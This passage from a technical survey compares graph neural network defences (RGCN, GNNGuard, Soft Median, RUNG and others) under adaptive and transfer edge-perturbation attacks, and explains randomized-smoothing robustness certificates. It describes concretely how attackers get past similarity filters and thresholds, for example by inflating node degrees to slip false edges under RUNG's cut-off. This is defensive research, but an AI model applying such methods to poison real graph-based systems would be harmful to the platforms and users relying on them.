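To summarise the bottom row in one number, they used the relative area under the curve (RAUC). It is the area between the defence's accuracy $c(b)$ at budget $b$ and the accuracy $a_{\text{words}}$ of the words-only classifier:

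$$\mathrm{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{words}}\big)\,db.$$

The integral ends at $b_0$, where the curve drops to the accuracy of the words-only classifier. Beyond that point, the defender would do better to ignore the graph, so further drops in accuracy don't matter. The result is then rescaled so that the words-only classifier scores 0% and a perfect classifier scores 100%.

In the example, the curve reaches 60% at a budget of 10%. The area is

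$$5\times\frac{20+10}{2}+5\times\frac{10+0}{2}=100.$$

A perfect classifier would have an area of $40\times15=600$ over the range up to 15%, so the RAUC is 17%. With the transfer attack alone, the area would be 255 and the RAUC 43%. Using only one of the adaptive attacks would also give a slightly higher RAUC than using both, 20% for the first and 19% for the second.

The RAUC also penalises a defence that gains robustness by sacrificing clean accuracy. If a defence had 62% accuracy at every attack budget, no attack would lower its accuracy, but its RAUC would be only 5%.

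The floor isn't necessary for local attacks. These attacks flipped nearly all targets within the largest budget, so the ordinary area under the curve already measures how quickly the targets flipped as the budget grew. Across the whole study, the adaptive attacks lowered the two kinds of score by 40% on average.

### Should there be a limit for each node?

A global budget limits the total number of changes but not how many the attacker can make at one node. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) found that many of the nodes whose predicted class changed under a global attack had more changed edges than they originally had neighbours. If a paper with two citations to neural network papers gains five to theory papers, it is no longer obvious that "theory" is the wrong class for it.

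They therefore developed an attack with a limit on edge changes at each node as well as a total budget. It builds on PR-BCD, a variant of PGD for large graphs that considers only a random sample of node pairs at a time. In most of their tests, the attacker could change at most half as many edges at a node as it had neighbours. With the same total budget, a plain GCN on Cora-ML kept 48.5% accuracy with this limit and 38.0% without it.

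Mujkanovic and colleagues set no such limit in their global attacks, so some of the errors may be on nodes whose neighbourhoods the attacker had almost completely replaced. No method that relies on the graph could do well on those nodes. This makes the absolute scores look worse, but the plain GCN faced the same budgets.

### Reusing the attacked graphs

Designing an adaptive attack takes time, so Mujkanovic and colleagues published the changed graphs from their attacks as a ready-made test for new defences. If a defence loses its advantage over a GCN on even one of these graphs, it isn't robust, and no new attack is needed to show this.

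Attacks often transfer between defences. Graphs made to poison Pro-GNN and RGCN were particularly harmful to other models. But when every global attack was tried on every model, the attack designed for a model harmed it most in 15 of 16 cases.

A defence that passes the test may therefore still be weak. Mujkanovic and colleagues give the example of GCN-SVD, which would pass part of the test if it were new and the collection contained no graphs made to attack it. The attack designed for it, which favours edges to hubs, breaks it completely. Attacks on the other defences would not have revealed this weakness, because those defences have different ones.

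### Robustness from remembering the clean graph

A model can also do well in an evasion test because it has memorised the answers. The usual citation benchmarks are transductive, so the test nodes and all their edges are in the graph during training. In an evasion test, that training graph is clean.

Gosch and colleagues point out that there is a trivial way to win. The defender saves the clean graph during training and, whatever graph arrives later, runs the model on the saved one:

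$$\tilde f(\tilde A,X)=f(A,X)\quad\text{for every changed graph }\tilde A.$$

If a model always predicts from a stored copy of the clean graph, no attack can affect its predictions, so even an undefended GCN becomes perfectly robust without losing accuracy. If the model $f$ has the lowest possible error on the clean graph, this is also an optimal solution to the adversarial training problem. Like continuing to use Pro-GNN's January matrix in February, however, it is useless on a platform where the graph changes.

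Some real defences get part of the same advantage, though none is as blatant. For example, the adversarial training that Xu and colleagues proposed also uses self-training. The defender trains an ordinary model on the clean graph, uses it to predict labels for the test nodes, and then trains the final model on those predictions as well. The final model has therefore learned from a label for each test node, predicted from the clean graph, before the attack begins.

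When Gosch and colleagues tested self-training and adversarial training separately on Cora, most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adversarial training alone sometimes made the model less robust. They then applied both to GPRGNN, the more flexible network that did well without any cleaning of the graph, and let the attacker change as many edges during training as the graph had. The model's accuracy stayed almost constant even under severe attacks because it had learned to ignore the edges and match each paper's words to the label given for that paper in training.

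The remedy is an inductive test, in which the researcher removes the validation and test nodes from the graph before training and adds them back for the evaluation, so the model can't have memorised anything about them. Gosch and colleagues found that adversarial training still helped GPRGNN in this harder test. On Cora-ML, under an adaptive attack with no limit per node, GPRGNN scored 69.0% with adversarial training and 46.6% without it.

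Poisoning tests don't have this problem, because the defender never sees the clean graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues used transductive evasion tests, but they excluded adversarial training, where the effect is best documented.

### Testing practice in 2025 and 2026

Mujkanovic and colleagues reviewed the field and found virtually no defence papers with adaptive tests. The two exceptions were GCN-SVD, which its designers attacked with LowBlow, and the Soft Median, which Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues attacked directly with gradients. Many papers didn't say clearly that their attacks were transferred from another model. Researchers who reported using PGD without further detail had almost always run it on a GCN and not on their own defence.

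Recent practice is mixed, though a few examples can't show how common adaptive tests have become. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) tests its method for cleaning attacked graphs against both a standard gray-box poisoning attack and an adaptive attacker who knows every detail of the defence. Zhu and Lan's 2026 robustness tests of ExpectileGCN included no optimised attack.

In GPromptShield, Song and colleagues define an adaptive attacker as one with complete information about the defender's model. But for the results they report under "adaptive attacks", they used ready-made graphs from the collection of Mujkanovic and colleagues, designed against GCN-SVD, GRAND, GNNGuard and GCN-Jaccard. None of these attacks was adapted to GPromptShield, so they are transfer attacks. Song and colleagues also left out the graphs made for Pro-GNN and RGCN, which had been the most harmful to other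 models in poisoning tests.

The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues leaves out attacks designed around a defence's core mechanism because, they argue, neither side knows the other's model or strategy in practice. This fairly describes many real attackers, and Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that transfer attacks matter for security. But it means a defence may do well only because the attacker doesn't know about it. That protection is fragile when the defence and its code are published and an attacker can get around a simple filter in half an hour. Athalye and colleagues argued that a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method, and query the model.

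Ngo and colleagues ran one attack, PR-BCD, directly on the defended models and found only marginal differences from the version computed on a fixed stand-in. This could mean that knowing the defence hardly helps, or that the attack wasn't getting useful gradients. In image classification, an attack that gains little from full access to the model is a warning sign of the second problem. A gradient attack that nobody has adjusted to a defence's filters and cut-offs could easily have it too, so the small difference is weak evidence that the defences would survive a properly adapted attack.

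## Where does each kind of defence fail against an informed attacker?

An attacker who knows the defence can remove most of its advantage over an undefended network. When Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced transfer attacks with adaptive ones, robustness scores fell by about 40% on average, and the fall was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Under the strongest global attacks, almost half of the seven defences did worse than a well-tuned GCN, and most of the others roughly matched it. GRAND and the Soft Median kept an advantage in some settings, but it was smaller than their designers had reported.

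The study found no trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Defences with high clean accuracy also tended to score well under global attack, whereas image classifiers often lose accuracy when they become more robust. This correlation may come partly from the RAUC, which penalises low clean accuracy.

Under the global attacks, nodes of every degree failed at about the same rate, which contradicts the belief that such attacks mostly hit nodes with few neighbours. In local attacks, the number of edge changes needed grew in proportion to the target's degree, so one change at a node with one neighbour succeeded about as often as five changes at a node with five.

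Hou and colleagues, who designed RUNG, later ran their own evasion attacks on many of the same defences. These are the accuracies on Cora-ML after a global attack changed 20% of the edges:

| Model | Transfer attack from a GCN | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| GCN | 62.1% | 60.9% |
| RGCN | 64.4% | 59.8% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 68.4% | 60.0% |
| Pro-GNN | 64.8% | 63.0% |
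| GRAND | 70.0% | 61.6% |
| GNNGuard | 74.8% | 63.1% |
| Soft Median | 73.0% | 69.5% |
| RUNG-L1 | 75.1% | 68.1% |
| RUNG | 81.3% | 71.8% |

Every defence is more accurate than the GCN in the first column. In the second column, RGCN and GCN-Jaccard are less accurate than the GCN, while Pro-GNN, GRAND and GNNGuard are more accurate by about two points or less. All five are less accurate in that column than a classifier that ignores the graph.

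### RGCN

RGCN was the easiest of the seven to attack with gradients, because the variances, the discount $\exp(-\gamma v)$ and the weighted sums all have usable derivatives, and the attacker can treat the random noise from sampling as a constant. The gradient therefore accounts for the discount, so following it leads the attacker to false neighbours whose variance is low enough for them to keep their influence.

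Mujkanovic and colleagues made only one adjustment, for attacks that differentiate through training. RGCN's sampling step takes the square root of the variance plus a small constant $\epsilon$, and the slope of that square root is

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}.$$

At $v=0$ and the usual $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, the slope is 5,000, which can ruin a calculation that runs through many training steps. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-2}$ during the attack lowers the slope to 5.

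RGCN's accuracy differs only slightly between the two kinds of test, but enough to change whether it beats the GCN. With 40% of the edges changed, Hou and colleagues measured 52.6% for RGCN and 49.8% for the GCN under the transfer attack, and 46.1% and 48.4% under adaptive attacks. One would expect this because RGCN's discount depends only on the neighbour sending its representation.

### GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD

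In the study by Mujkanovic and colleagues, attackers got past GCN-Jaccard by linking papers that shared at least some vocabulary. Their edges joined papers of different classes as often as the edges in attacks on a plain GCN did, so the filter hardly restricted their choice of harmful pairs.

The result also held on a much larger graph, ogbn-arxiv, which has about 170,000 papers. The version of the filter for this graph used cosine similarity because its features are not word lists. It gave some protection against a transfer attack but did slightly worse than the GCN under an adaptive attack. The test used only one random seed.

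GCN-SVD did far worse. On Cora-ML, its accuracy fell below 24% with a budget of 2%, or about 100 edges. Its RAUC under global evasion was below 2%, where 0% corresponds to the words-only classifier. Even the simplest gradient attack, which computes the gradient once and makes all changes together, was effective against GCN-SVD, though it was weak against every other defence.

In the earlier example, two hubs each link to nine papers that have no other links, and the filter keeps the four largest singular values. If the attacker links the two hubs, the graph still has only four nonzero singular values (3.54 twice and 2.54 twice), so the filter keeps the false edge at its full weight of 1. If the attacker instead links two outer papers from different groups, the number of nonzero singular values rises to six, and the filter reduces the false edge's weight to 0.25. The approximation used in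 the attack predicts weights of 1 and 0.11, so it underestimates the second but ranks the two edges correctly.

The edge that survives also reaches the most nodes. In a two-layer GCN, a link between the hubs brings new information to all 20 papers, because every outer paper is within two steps of the other hub. A link between two outer papers brings new information only to those two papers and their hubs.

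A GCN also keeps links between hubs at full strength, yet GCN-SVD did much worse. This is probably because its filter, which kept only 50 singular values in these experiments, removes much of the genuine graph. Ordinary papers then lose much of the information from their own neighbours and depend more on patterns around the hubs, which the attacker can change.

The attacked graphs are consistent with this explanation. Attacks on GCN-SVD changed the large singular values more, and the small ones less, than attacks on a plain GCN did. LowBlow, the earlier attack by GCN-SVD's designers, did less damage than these attacks on GCN-SVD, even though it could give edges fractional weights and connect every pair of nodes.

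### Pro-GNN

Pro-GNN was hard to attack for reasons that had little to do with robustness. One was that results depended on the random seed, as Mujkanovic and colleagues found when they tried to poison it. Their first attack had evidently exploited peculiarities of one training run. The GCN showed the same effect, but it was much stronger for a tuned Pro-GNN.

The first attack failed to find the more harmful edges that the researchers found by using several seeds, although those edges had been available all along. A defender could easily mistake this failure for protection, since a real attacker doesn't know the seed.

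The nuclear norm was the other obstacle, because it is slow to compute and awkward to differentiate. But leaving it out of the training copies didn't weaken the attacks on the complete defence. This suggests that the term did little against edges chosen this way. It had been the most useful single term in the original tests on Cora and Citeseer, but those tests used Metattack, which had chosen its edges by attacking a simpler model.

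An attack that takes several days of GPU time may deter some attackers, but most of the effort is needed only once, because the attacker can reuse the method and the resulting graphs also work against other models. For poisoning, the graphs made for Pro-GNN and RGCN were the strongest or nearly the strongest pair of transfer attacks to try against every model. Adding the graphs made for the Soft Median improved the attack only slightly.

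The researchers also used the Pro-GNN graphs to build new attacks. Their poisoning attacks on GRAND and the Soft Median worked when they started from edges that harmed Pro-GNN, but got stuck when they started from edges that harmed a GCN.

In the table above, Pro-GNN loses only 1.8 points when the attacker adapts, but its advantage was small to begin with. These results come from evasion tests, and Pro-GNN's designers claimed protection only against poisoning. Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested poisoning and reached the same overall conclusion.

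### GNNGuard

GNNGuard has the largest gap between transfer and adaptive attacks in the table, at 11.7 points. Its filter forces the attacker to make worse choices. The edges in adaptive attacks on GNNGuard joined papers with very similar features, and more of them joined papers of the same class than in attacks on a GCN. But enough pairs of similar papers from different classes remained for the attack to work.

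Attackers also deleted more edges than they did against a plain GCN. The filter can remove suspicious edges but can't restore missing ones. Suppose a positive score is correct, a paper's own words score $-0.3$, and its two genuine neighbours score $+0.4$ and $+0.5$. The plain average is $+0.2$, so the paper is classified correctly. Inserting a neighbour at $-2$ would reverse the result, but the filter will probably catch such a dissimilar paper. If the attacker instead deletes both genuine edges, only the $-0.3$ remains. This works on nodes that can't be classified correctly without their neighbours, and it may be why deletions mattered more in local attacks than in global ones. Even so, most changes were insertions for every model in the study.

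Hou and colleagues identified a further weakness in any filter built into a GCN. A GCN multiplies the representations by a new weight matrix in every layer, so two papers that look very different in the first layer may look alike in the second. An edge that the filter cuts in one layer can therefore come back in the next.

RUNG avoids this by applying all its trained weights before averaging over the graph. In a network of this kind, differences between linked nodes were about four times as strongly correlated from layer to layer as in a GCN. When Hou and colleagues put RUNG's edge weights into a GCN, accuracy on Cora-ML with 40% of edges changed was 56.5%, compared with 65.1% for RUNG itself.

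### The Soft Median and GRAND

Attackers deleted more edges from the Soft Median's graphs too, but for a different reason. Inserting an extreme value moves a mean a long way, while deleting an ordinary one moves it only a little. For a median, the two can be equally effective. Take the paper and its four neighbours from the earlier example, with the values $-0.3$, 0.4, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2:

| | Mean | Median |
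|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Insert a neighbour at $-8$ | $-0.80$ | 0.65 |
| Delete the neighbour at 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Inserting or deleting an edge moves the median half a place down the ranking. Because the median limits the effect of an insertion, deletion becomes competitive, so an attacker can use whichever is available.

When attackers did insert edges, local attacks tended to choose papers with somewhat similar features, which the Soft Median doesn't treat as outliers. This was less noticeable in global attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest that a large number of false edges changes what counts as an outlier.

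The Soft Median still kept more of its advantage than the other GCN-based defences. At 20% of edges changed it led the GCN by 8.6 points under adaptive attack, compared with 10.9 under the transfer attack. The results of local attacks show where its protection ends. Here the budget is a percentage of the number of neighbours the target has, and the figures are the shares of targets on Cora-ML that Hou and colleagues found still correctly classified:

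| Budget | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| GCN | 82.7% | 40.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GNNGuard | 82.7% | 44.0% | 30.7% | 14.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Soft Median | 80.0% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 46.7% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| RUNG-L1 | 84.0% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 53.3% | 22.0% | 14.0% |
| RUNG | 84.0% | 75.3% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 69.3% | 69.3% |

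The Soft Median's accuracy drops from 46.7% to 8.0% when the attacker's budget rises from 100% to 150%, and on Citeseer it drops from 56.0% to 8.7%. This is about where the breakdown point implies the defence should fail, because an attacker who inserts as many edges as the target already had controls just under half of the aggregated values. Accuracy also falls well before that point, which the breakdown point does not rule out.

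Mujkanovic and colleagues may have overestimated the Soft Median's robustness in their local tests. Their greedy brute-force attack was the strongest against most other models, but they did not run it on the Soft Median because recomputing the diffusion for every trial took too long.

GRAND's advantage depended on the dataset. Mujkanovic and colleagues found it a good choice for Citeseer but less strong on Cora-ML. Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in local attacks with a budget of half the target's degree. GRAND classified 44.0% of targets correctly on Citeseer, compared with 27.3% for the GCN, and 18.7% on Cora-ML, compared with 12.0%. Under global attack on Citeseer, however, GRAND was less than two points ahead of the GCN at every budget.

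Part of GRAND's remaining advantage may be that it is hard to attack, because its random blanking of features makes the attacker's gradients noisy. Mujkanovic and colleagues reduced this noise by using the same random seed in every round of the attack, and used fewer random copies to save memory. A better attack could narrow the gap.

### RUNG

RUNG gives zero weight to neighbours beyond a threshold $\gamma$, and it has done best in adaptive tests so far. Even when the attacker's budget was twice the target's degree, RUNG correctly classified 69.3% of local targets on Cora-ML, compared with 14.0% for RUNG-L1, which has no threshold. Adding a threshold to TWIRLS, an older network with an L1-type penalty, raised its accuracy from 12.0% to 40.7% at the same budget.

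An informed attacker still does much more damage than a transfer attack. With 40% of edges changed in a global attack on Cora-ML, RUNG's accuracy is 77.9% under the transfer attack and 65.1% under the adaptive one, about the same as the words-only classifier's 65.0%. On Citeseer, its accuracy drops to the words-only level when 20% of edges are changed. Under local attack on Cora-ML, its accuracy is slightly below that level at budgets of 100% and above, though the difference is well within the variation between runs.

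RUNG's accuracy therefore falls roughly to what the features alone would give and then stays close to that level. This fits its design, because the node's own starting value remains if the filter rejects the neighbours. On a graph like Polblogs, where nodes have no features, RUNG would have no similar fallback.

The attackers responded to the threshold by choosing edges between nodes that differed only slightly. These edges pass the filter, but each does less harm. Hou and colleagues also found that a lower threshold removes more false edges but slightly lowers clean accuracy, a mild trade-off that the earlier study did not find. They used $\gamma=3$ for the results reported here. With $\gamma=0.5$, RUNG's accuracy on Cora stayed above 70% even when the number of changed edges was more than half the number in the original graph, but a defender would need to know in advance to expect such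 a large attack.

In other tests, RUNG reached 61.2% accuracy on ogbn-arxiv with 10% of edges changed, compared with 50.1% for the Soft Median and 41.8% for the GCN. Adversarial training raised RUNG's accuracy on Cora-ML from 65.1% to 69.1% at the 40% budget.

There are two reasons to treat these numbers as provisional. First, RUNG's threshold hides gradients from the attacker, except those from an edge's small effect on node degrees, much as GNNGuard's does. Mujkanovic and colleagues rearranged GNNGuard's calculation to recover the hidden gradients. Hou and colleagues describe one PGD procedure for all their models and mention no such change for RUNG.

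The other reason is that the attacker can influence the differences that RUNG measures. RUNG divides each representation by the square root of the node's degree before comparing them. Suppose a false edge joins nodes with the values $+3$ and $-3$, and each has two neighbours, counting the other. The difference is $6/\sqrt2\approx4.24$, so with a threshold of 3 the edge gets no weight. If the attacker adds three more edges to each node, the difference falls to $6/\sqrt5\approx2.68$, and the false edge gets a positive weight. The new edges count towards the degree even if RUNG gives them no weight. It isn't clear how much damage an attack could do this way, because the resulting weights may be small and the extra edges count against the attacker's budget.

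Both problems call for an attack built specifically for RUNG, and nobody appears to have published one.

### Newer structure learners

Methods that relearn the graph have had fewer adaptive tests since Pro-GNN. Hou and colleagues tested GARNET, which builds a new graph from the strongest patterns in the old one. With 20% of Cora-ML's edges changed, GARNET kept 66.4% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for the GCN. Under local attack it classified 42.7% of targets correctly at a budget of 100% and 11.6% at 150%, much like the Soft Median. But GARNET's nearest-neighbour step has no useful gradient, which may have weakened this attack too.

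*RGDM* (2026) proposes a defence that generates additional graph structure, selects edges from it and pushes the result towards low rank. SG-GSR then trains on the augmented graph. In one test, an attacker who knows the defence uses Metattack to change 25% of the edges in the augmented graph itself. The generated structure still improves SG-GSR.

That is a demanding test of SG-GSR, but it starts after the generator has finished. An attacker on a real platform could usually change only the graph that goes into the defence, and would want changes that make the generator produce harmful edges. Another experiment in the paper comes closer to this attack by differentiating through the edge selection.

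A structure learner can also do badly without an informed attacker, because faults in the data it learns from carry over into the learned graph. *GaGSL* (2024) compares several structure learners under ordinary poisoning. One of them, IDGL, was less robust than a plain GCN on the Cancer dataset, possibly because of unbalanced labels or outliers. On Cora, random noise in the features alone pushed IDGL below the GCN at the two highest noise levels.

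### Harmful edges that pass the filter

Most of these failures occur because the defence penalises edges with one property, such as low word overlap or a poor fit with the main patterns in the graph, and an informed attacker can still use any edge without that property.

A filter usually leaves the attacker far more node pairs than the budget can cover, so its protection depends on how harmful the remaining edges are. The Cora-ML graph in these tests has about 3.1 million pairs of nodes, and a 5% budget is about 250 edges. A filter that blocked 99% of all pairs would still leave about 31,000, or more than 120 for every edge the attacker can change.

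Extra terms in the training loss have the same weakness. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that an attacker can add the same terms to the attack's own loss to find changes that satisfy them. Requiring several properties at once leaves the attacker fewer edges to choose from, but Pro-GNN, which combines low rank, sparsity and feature smoothness, still failed. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* now assumes an adaptive attacker who looks for changes that get past the cleaning step and do the most harm afterwards.

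### How much does a real attacker know?

The main objection to all these results is that real attackers rarely know so much. Ngo and colleagues call full access to the model and labels a strong and often unrealistic assumption. Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything, and give this as a reason their own methods are unlikely to help real attackers. They defend the assumption because a model that withstands a fully informed attacker probably has few weaknesses left for anyone else to find, and because they think the designers of a defence should have to show that it works.

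Some of these methods are very useful if the attacker doesn't know about the defence. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, one edge change chosen by Nettack flipped 29.6% of a GCN's correct predictions on Cora but only 6.8% of GNNGuard's. Averaged across seven attacks and three citation graphs, about 5% of GNNGuard's correct predictions were flipped by evasion and 6% by poisoning.

However, low flip rates can be misleading. On the heterophilous graph Chameleon, GNNGuard deleted every edge, so no attack changed any prediction. Ngo and colleagues rightly treat this as a weakness, since the model had stopped using the graph.

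An attacker may also need much less than full knowledge. Hou and colleagues attacked one trained copy of RUNG and applied the changes to another copy with different weights. This was only slightly weaker than a direct attack, so knowing the method was nearly as good as knowing the weights. For the defences with L1-type penalties, the most damaging transfer attacks generally came from other defences of that type, so an attacker may only need to guess the family. An attacker can use the poisoned graphs made for Pro-GNN and RGCN without knowing anything about the target's defence.

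In the PR-BCD tests by Ngo and colleagues, one edge change chosen with access to the defended model flipped 27.7% of RGCN's predictions on Cora, while one chosen on a fixed stand-in model flipped 32.4%. The informed attack was also weaker for every larger number of changes tested, up to five. An attacker with access to the defended model could always have used the stand-in's edges, so the direct attack must have missed better ones, and the results don't show that access is useless to an attacker.

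Real attackers also face limits on which edges they can change, and those limits may matter more than what they know. Someone who controls a few accounts can create links from those accounts but can't delete a link between two strangers. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) studies attackers who can only add traffic between machines or add new machines. In one attack, compromised machines send up to 20 extra flows to random others, which requires no knowledge of the detector. For the Menti botnet, the undefended detector's average detection rate under this attack was 0.027, and adversarial training raised it to 0.926.

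## What can be proved about these defences?

Attacks give an upper bound on a defence's robustness, and certificates give a lower bound. If an attacker flips a prediction with six edge changes, the prediction withstands at most five. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the prediction, so a certificate for two edge changes means the prediction withstands at least two. The true number is then between two and five. No later attack can disprove a certificate, but the certified number can be far below the true one, and the lack of a certificate doesn't show that a harmful change exists.

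Trying every change isn't an option, since Cora-ML offers nearly eight trillion ways to change just two pairs of nodes.

### Randomized smoothing

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, avoid this search by certifying a slightly different classifier. They make many randomly altered copies of the graph, run the same trained GNN on each copy, and take a majority vote:

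$$g(A)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big(f(\phi(A))=c\big).$$

Here $f$ is the GNN, and $\phi$ deletes each existing edge with probability $p_-$ and adds each missing one with probability $p_+$. Earlier methods used one rate for both, which doesn't work on sparse graphs. On Cora-ML, a rate of 1% would add about 28 random edges to each node, which has only about six real ones.

To certify a node against $r_a$ added and $r_d$ deleted edges, the defender takes these steps:

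1. Make the random copies and count the votes for each class.
2. Compute a lower confidence bound $p$ on the winning class's true share of the vote.
3. Work out the smallest share that this class could have on any graph within the budget, given only that its share on the present graph is $p$.
4. If the result is above one half, the node is certified.

The third step is simplest if the noise only deletes edges. Suppose that $p_-=0.8$ and that the right class has 95% of the vote.

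If the attacker adds $r$ edges, the noise deletes all of them with probability $0.8^r$. This leaves an ordinary noisy copy of the clean graph, and 95% of the votes on such copies are correct. In the worst case every other vote is wrong, so the correct class gets at least $0.95\times0.8^r$ of the votes.

If the attacker deletes $r$ edges, a noisy copy of the attacked graph has the same distribution as a noisy copy of the clean graph in which the noise deleted those $r$ edges. The noise deletes all $r$ of them with probability $0.8^r$. In the worst case, all of the 5% of wrong votes come from such copies, so the right class still gets at least $1-0.05/0.8^r$ of the votes on the attacked graph.

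| Edges changed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed share after additions | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Guaranteed share after deletions | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

The certificate covers two additions or ten deletions. Even a unanimous vote would cover only three additions, since $0.8^4$ is below one half.

When the noise can both add and delete edges, the possible noisy graphs fall into $r_a+r_d+1$ groups, according to how many of the attacker's node pairs the noise has flipped. Within group $q$, every graph has the same ratio between its probability as a copy of the clean graph and as a copy of the attacked one:

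$$\eta_q=\Big(\frac{p_+}{1-p_-}\Big)^{q-r_d}\Big(\frac{p_-}{1-p_+}\Big)^{q-r_a}.$$

In the worst case, the correct votes fill the groups with the highest ratios first, because those groups matter least after the attack. The number of groups doesn't depend on the size of the graph, but an earlier method could need about $n^4$ groups for a graph with $n$ nodes. With a million copies, Bojchevski and colleagues certified all of Cora-ML's test nodes in under 25 minutes.

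They also point out that the defender's graph may already contain false edges. Deleting those edges would restore the clean graph. A certificate for ten deletions therefore proves that up to ten inserted edges have not changed the vote, provided that the network's weights don't depend on the attacked graph.

Stronger noise gives larger certificates. If $p_-$ were 0.95 and the right class still had 95% of the vote, the certificate would cover 12 additions, but each copy would keep only one edge in twenty. At $p_-=1$ it would cover any number of changes, but the GNN would be classifying from words alone.

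### Certified results for the Soft Medoid

Geisler and colleagues used this method to compare the Soft Medoid with other defences on Cora-ML. The noise only added edges when they tested additions ($p_+=0.001$) and only deleted edges when they tested deletions ($p_-=0.4$). Each vote used 10,000 copies.

Their score is the share of test nodes that are both correct and certified, summed over all budgets. For additions, this is just the share certified against a single edge. Noise at this rate adds a given false edge to only one copy in a thousand, so the right class needs more than 99.95% of the vote. Two edges would require more than 99.99995%, which 10,000 copies can't establish even if they all give the same prediction.

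| Model | Correct and certified against one added edge | Deletions covered per correct node, on average | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 21% | 5.4 | 82.3% |
| GCN with diffusion | 20% | 5.3 | 83.5% |
| APPNP | 39% | 5.5 | 84.1% |
| RGCN | 12% | 5.0 | 79.3% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 1% | 5.4 | 77.5% |
| GCN-SVD | 8% | 3.1 | 77.2% |
| Median with diffusion | 32% | 5.7 | 80.1% |
| Medoid with diffusion | 51% | 6.3 | 72.4% |
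| Soft Medoid with diffusion, $T=1$ | 52% | 5.7 | 82.3% |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion, $T=0.2$ | 66% | 6.3 | 77.0% |

At $T=1$, the Soft Medoid more than doubles the GCN's certified share for additions at the same clean accuracy. At $T=0.2$, it triples the GCN's share but has lower accuracy. The gain is larger on Citeseer, from 11% to 60%. For deletions, all the models except GCN-SVD have similar certified shares. Even a unanimous vote at these settings would certify robustness to only about seven deletions, and the plain GCN is fairly close to that.

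RGCN, GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD all have lower certified shares for added edges than the GCN they were meant to improve. APPNP, which spreads predictions over the graph by a random walk, does better than all three, although it was not designed as a defence. RGCN's random sampling may lower its certified share, since certifying a prediction against one added edge requires a nearly unanimous vote.

The Soft Medoid needs the larger neighbourhood that diffusion provides. Geisler and colleagues report results without diffusion only at $T=50$, where the Soft Medoid is close to a plain mean and certifies 21%, the same as the GCN. While the Soft Medoid with diffusion improves certified robustness to changed edges, the score for certified robustness to changed *features* falls from 5.73 for the GCN to 2.90 for the Soft Medoid at $T=0.2$.

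These guarantees apply to the majority vote, at 95% confidence, so a defender has to run the network 10,000 times to get them. They cover only evasion, because the weights stay fixed. The calculation uses only the vote counts, so the guarantees must hold even for the least robust classifier that could have produced those counts, and a real GNN may be much more robust than its certificate.

### Why the breakdown point doesn't certify a network

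The breakdown point guarantees only that a minority of false neighbours can't move an aggregation arbitrarily far, and a smaller shift may be enough to change the class. Geisler and colleagues prove a limit of $(n+1)M$ on the shift for $n$ values, where $M$ is the largest distance from a genuine value to the original estimate, but they call this limit rather loose. In the earlier example of a paper with the values $-0.3$, 0.4, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, the medoid is 0.9 and $M=1.2$. The limit is therefore 7.2, but a shift of 0.9 is enough to reach the class boundary.

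We can prove that a minority of false values can't push the median in a single layer outside the range of the genuine values. If the genuine values are all positive, the median stays positive, so the prediction can't change.

This argument fails in a second layer, because the values from genuine neighbours are no longer fixed. Suppose a paper has four neighbours that have no other links. Each neighbour aggregates two values, its own and the paper's, so two false edges are enough to break its median. With six false edges, none of them attached to the paper itself, the attacker can control three of the four neighbours, and so three of the five values that the paper aggregates in the second layer.

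The weight matrix between the layers can also magnify a small shift. A proof that certifies the whole network would have to track the worst shifts through both layers for every way of spreading the budget over the graph. Geisler and colleagues did not derive a sharp limit even for one layer, leaving that to others. Their certified results come entirely from smoothing, which does not use the breakdown point.

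### Why a learned graph is harder to certify

Smoothing works for any function of the graph, so in principle $f$ could be the whole of Pro-GNN, including its training. A poisoning certificate would require $f$ to include training, and each noisy copy of the graph would then need its own training run.

If one run took ten minutes, 10,000 copies would take 69 days of computing and a million would take 19 years. The defender could run them in parallel and use the same runs for every test node, but this would still take far more computing than passing 10,000 graphs through an already trained network. The noise would probably also make the votes less decisive, because random edges raise the rank of the adjacency matrix and join dissimilar papers, the same signs of an attack that Pro-GNN is designed to detect.

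The alternative is to analyse the training. Pro-GNN's combined objective can have many local minima, and one changed edge could lead training to a different one. A proof would have to cover every graph that training might produce.

A filter such as GCN-Jaccard is much easier to analyse. Whether it keeps an edge depends only on the word lists of the two nodes the edge joins, so the defender can work out in advance which false edges would survive. The GCN trained on the filtered graph would still need its own certificate.

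### Replacing training with a kernel problem

Any trained network has the same difficulty with poisoning. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, get round it for very wide networks. Their method, QPCert, relies on the result that training an infinitely wide network with a suitable loss is equivalent to training a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier. Its score for node $t$ is

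$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti},$$

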